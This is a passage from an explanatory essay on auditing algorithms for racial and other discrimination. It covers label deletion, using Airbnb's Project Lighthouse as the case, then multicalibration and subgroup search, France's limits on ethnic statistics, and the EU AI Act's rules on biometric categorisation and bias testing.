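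### Separate storage and deletion

Many companies would find it easier to save an inferred race in each customer's record, but other programs could then use it to choose prices or advertisements. Keeping audit labels in a separate system prevents this, and deleting them prevents a later owner or government from finding a new use for them, as the German occupiers did with the Dutch population register. Once the labels are deleted, the company can still change a rule for everybody, but it cannot correct individual decisions, such as by reordering a list of candidates by group, because it no longer knows who belongs to which group.

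Deletion also makes mistakes harder to trace. In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Latino or Hispanic had a 2021 success rate of 94.4 per cent, the highest of any group. In its 2024 update, Airbnb gave the rate for the same year as 93.4 per cent, below that of guests perceived as white, and did not explain the change. If Airbnb followed its 30-day rule, nobody can now recalculate the figure from the original data. Having an outside auditor check the calculation before the deletion date would have reduced this problem.

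If a company deletes its labels every month, feedback becomes less likely but also harder to detect.

### Groups that nobody chose in advance

An audit by sex and race can miss a badly treated group that is not on its list. Suppose a lender's program estimates that each of 400 applicants has a 50 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and the lender approves them all to test the forecasts.

| | Town | Countryside |
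|---|---|---|
| Women | 70 of 100 repaid | 30 of 100 repaid |
| Men | 30 of 100 repaid | 70 of 100 repaid |

Half of the women repaid, and so did half of the men, half of the townspeople and half of the country people. An auditor who checked sex and location separately would conclude that the forecasts were right for every group. But the program underestimated the chance that women in towns would repay by 20 percentage points. If the lender requires a 60 per cent chance of repayment, it will turn these women away although most of them would repay.

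Forecasts are calibrated if half the people given a 50 per cent chance of repaying do repay, and likewise for every other percentage. In 2018 the computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires forecasts to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection of overlapping groups. Their method searches the collection for a group whose outcomes differ too much from the forecasts, corrects the forecasts for that group, and searches again. In the example, it could raise the forecast for women in towns to 70 per cent and then correct the other three groups. Each correction would lower the average squared error by 0.01, taking it from 0.25 to 0.21 after all four. The search must eventually stop because every correction reduces the error, which cannot fall below zero.

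In the same year, Michael Kearns and colleagues applied a similar idea to decisions, with a program that searches for the subgroup a system treats worst. Such searches can also find differences that are due to chance. Ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant define 59,049 possible groups because, for each fact, a group can include applicants for whom it is true, those for whom it is false, or both. Even if a lender treated all these groups alike, a test with a 5 per cent error rate would wrongly flag about 2,950 of them. An auditor therefore has to check each finding on new data.

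People are unlikely to identify with a group that has no name and may disappear in the next audit, so subgroup search should cause less hardening than a fixed list. But the law can do little for members of such a group, because anti-discrimination laws generally protect named characteristics such as sex and race. A woman in a town could complain of sex discrimination, but the lender would reply that its forecasts were right for women as a whole. People who share a phone model and a habit of applying at night would have an even weaker claim, and would not know they belonged to a group. To protect them, a legislature would have to define the group, and people could then claim membership of it.

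Hanna and colleagues add that groups derived from one kind of inequality may be meaningless elsewhere. For example, the groups a program finds in housing segregation data may not be the ones that matter in schools or courts. Subgroup search therefore seems more useful for supplementing an audit by race and sex than for replacing it.

Auditors can sometimes avoid sorting people into social groups by measuring the trait a program reacts to. When Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender recognition software, they sorted faces by skin tone because labels for race and ethnicity were unstable. This works when cameras handle dark skin badly, but no physical trait could replace caste.

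### France and the choice not to count

France does not ask about race or ethnicity in its census. Its constitution promises equality before the law without distinction of origin, race or religion, and a 1978 data protection law prohibits most processing of data on racial or ethnic origin. In November 2007 the Constitutional Council struck down a provision that would have made research on diversity and discrimination easier. It ruled that such studies could use objective data but could not be based on ethnic origin or race.

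Researchers have relied on birthplace and nationality instead. For the survey *Trajectoires et Origines*, two French public institutes asked about 22,000 people in 2008–09 where they and their parents were born. They could then compare, for instance, the children of Algerian immigrants with people whose parents were born in France. But a Black woman whose grandparents came from Senegal and whose parents were born in Paris would be counted in the second group. If employers rejected her because of her colour, her unemployment would raise that group's rate and make the measured gap smaller. A second survey in 2019–20 also asked about grandparents, which postpones the problem by a generation. In 2025, the census added an optional question about parents' birthplaces.

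Experiments can detect discrimination without labelling any real person. Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort sent French employers applications from invented women with the Senegalese surname Diouf. Employers responded favourably to 21 per cent of applications from "Marie Diouf" and 8 per cent of those from "Khadija Diouf", whose first name suggested that she was Muslim. The experiment recorded no real person's religion, but it could measure only the first step in hiring, not promotion or pay.

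French researchers have also used perceived identity. Fabien Jobard and René Lévy had observers record more than 500 police stops around two Paris railway stations in 2007–08. People who looked Black were about six times as likely to be stopped as people who looked white, and people who looked Arab almost eight times as likely.

France's restrictions have therefore not prevented research on discrimination, but they have made it depend on special projects. A French employer cannot routinely compare its selection rates by race in the way New York requires, so it may never discover a problem that researchers haven't studied. But France also has no official racial totals for politicians to fight over. It is unknown whether this has weakened racial identities, and there is reason to doubt it, because caste politics grew in India during the decades when the census did not count most castes.

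### The European Union's ban and its allowance for bias testing

Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned software that uses biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by race, political opinion, trade union membership, religious or philosophical belief, sex life or sexual orientation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies to a program that claims to infer race from a voice, but not to one that sorts people by skin colour. This distinction is narrow because a company could easily treat groups based on skin colour as races.

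The ban does not mention gender, age or caste, and names and addresses are not biometric data. So it does not stop companies from guessing gender from faces, age from conversations or caste from surnames, although data protection law still restricts such guesses.

The ban also exempts labelling lawfully obtained biometric datasets. For example, a developer may use software to label photographs by ethnic group to check that its training data represent each group. A company would be unwise to assume that it may also count the ethnic make-up of a crowd. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats software that estimates such attributes as outside the ban, but the Commission's guidelines list it as an example of individual categorisation.

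The AI Act originally let only developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, as IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports. The new Article 4a pays special attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a job site that learns from the applications its own advertisements produced. An organisation may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and must meet six conditions:

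- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
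- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection bodies had wanted to let organisations test for bias with sensitive data only where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious", according to Mondaq. The final text allows such testing for bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, but does not oblige the newly included organisations to do it. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product such as a lift.

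Project Lighthouse would not fit these rules well. It protects guests by dividing the information between two organisations, so that Airbnb never sees a perceived race next to a name. Article 4a keeps sensitive data within one organisation, and a regulator might decide that an outside labeller is another party. The article also covers only bias in AI systems, whereas Lighthouse measures hosts' decisions. To study those decisions in Europe, Airbnb would need a different legal basis for handling data on race, and in France it would also have to take the 2007 ruling into account.
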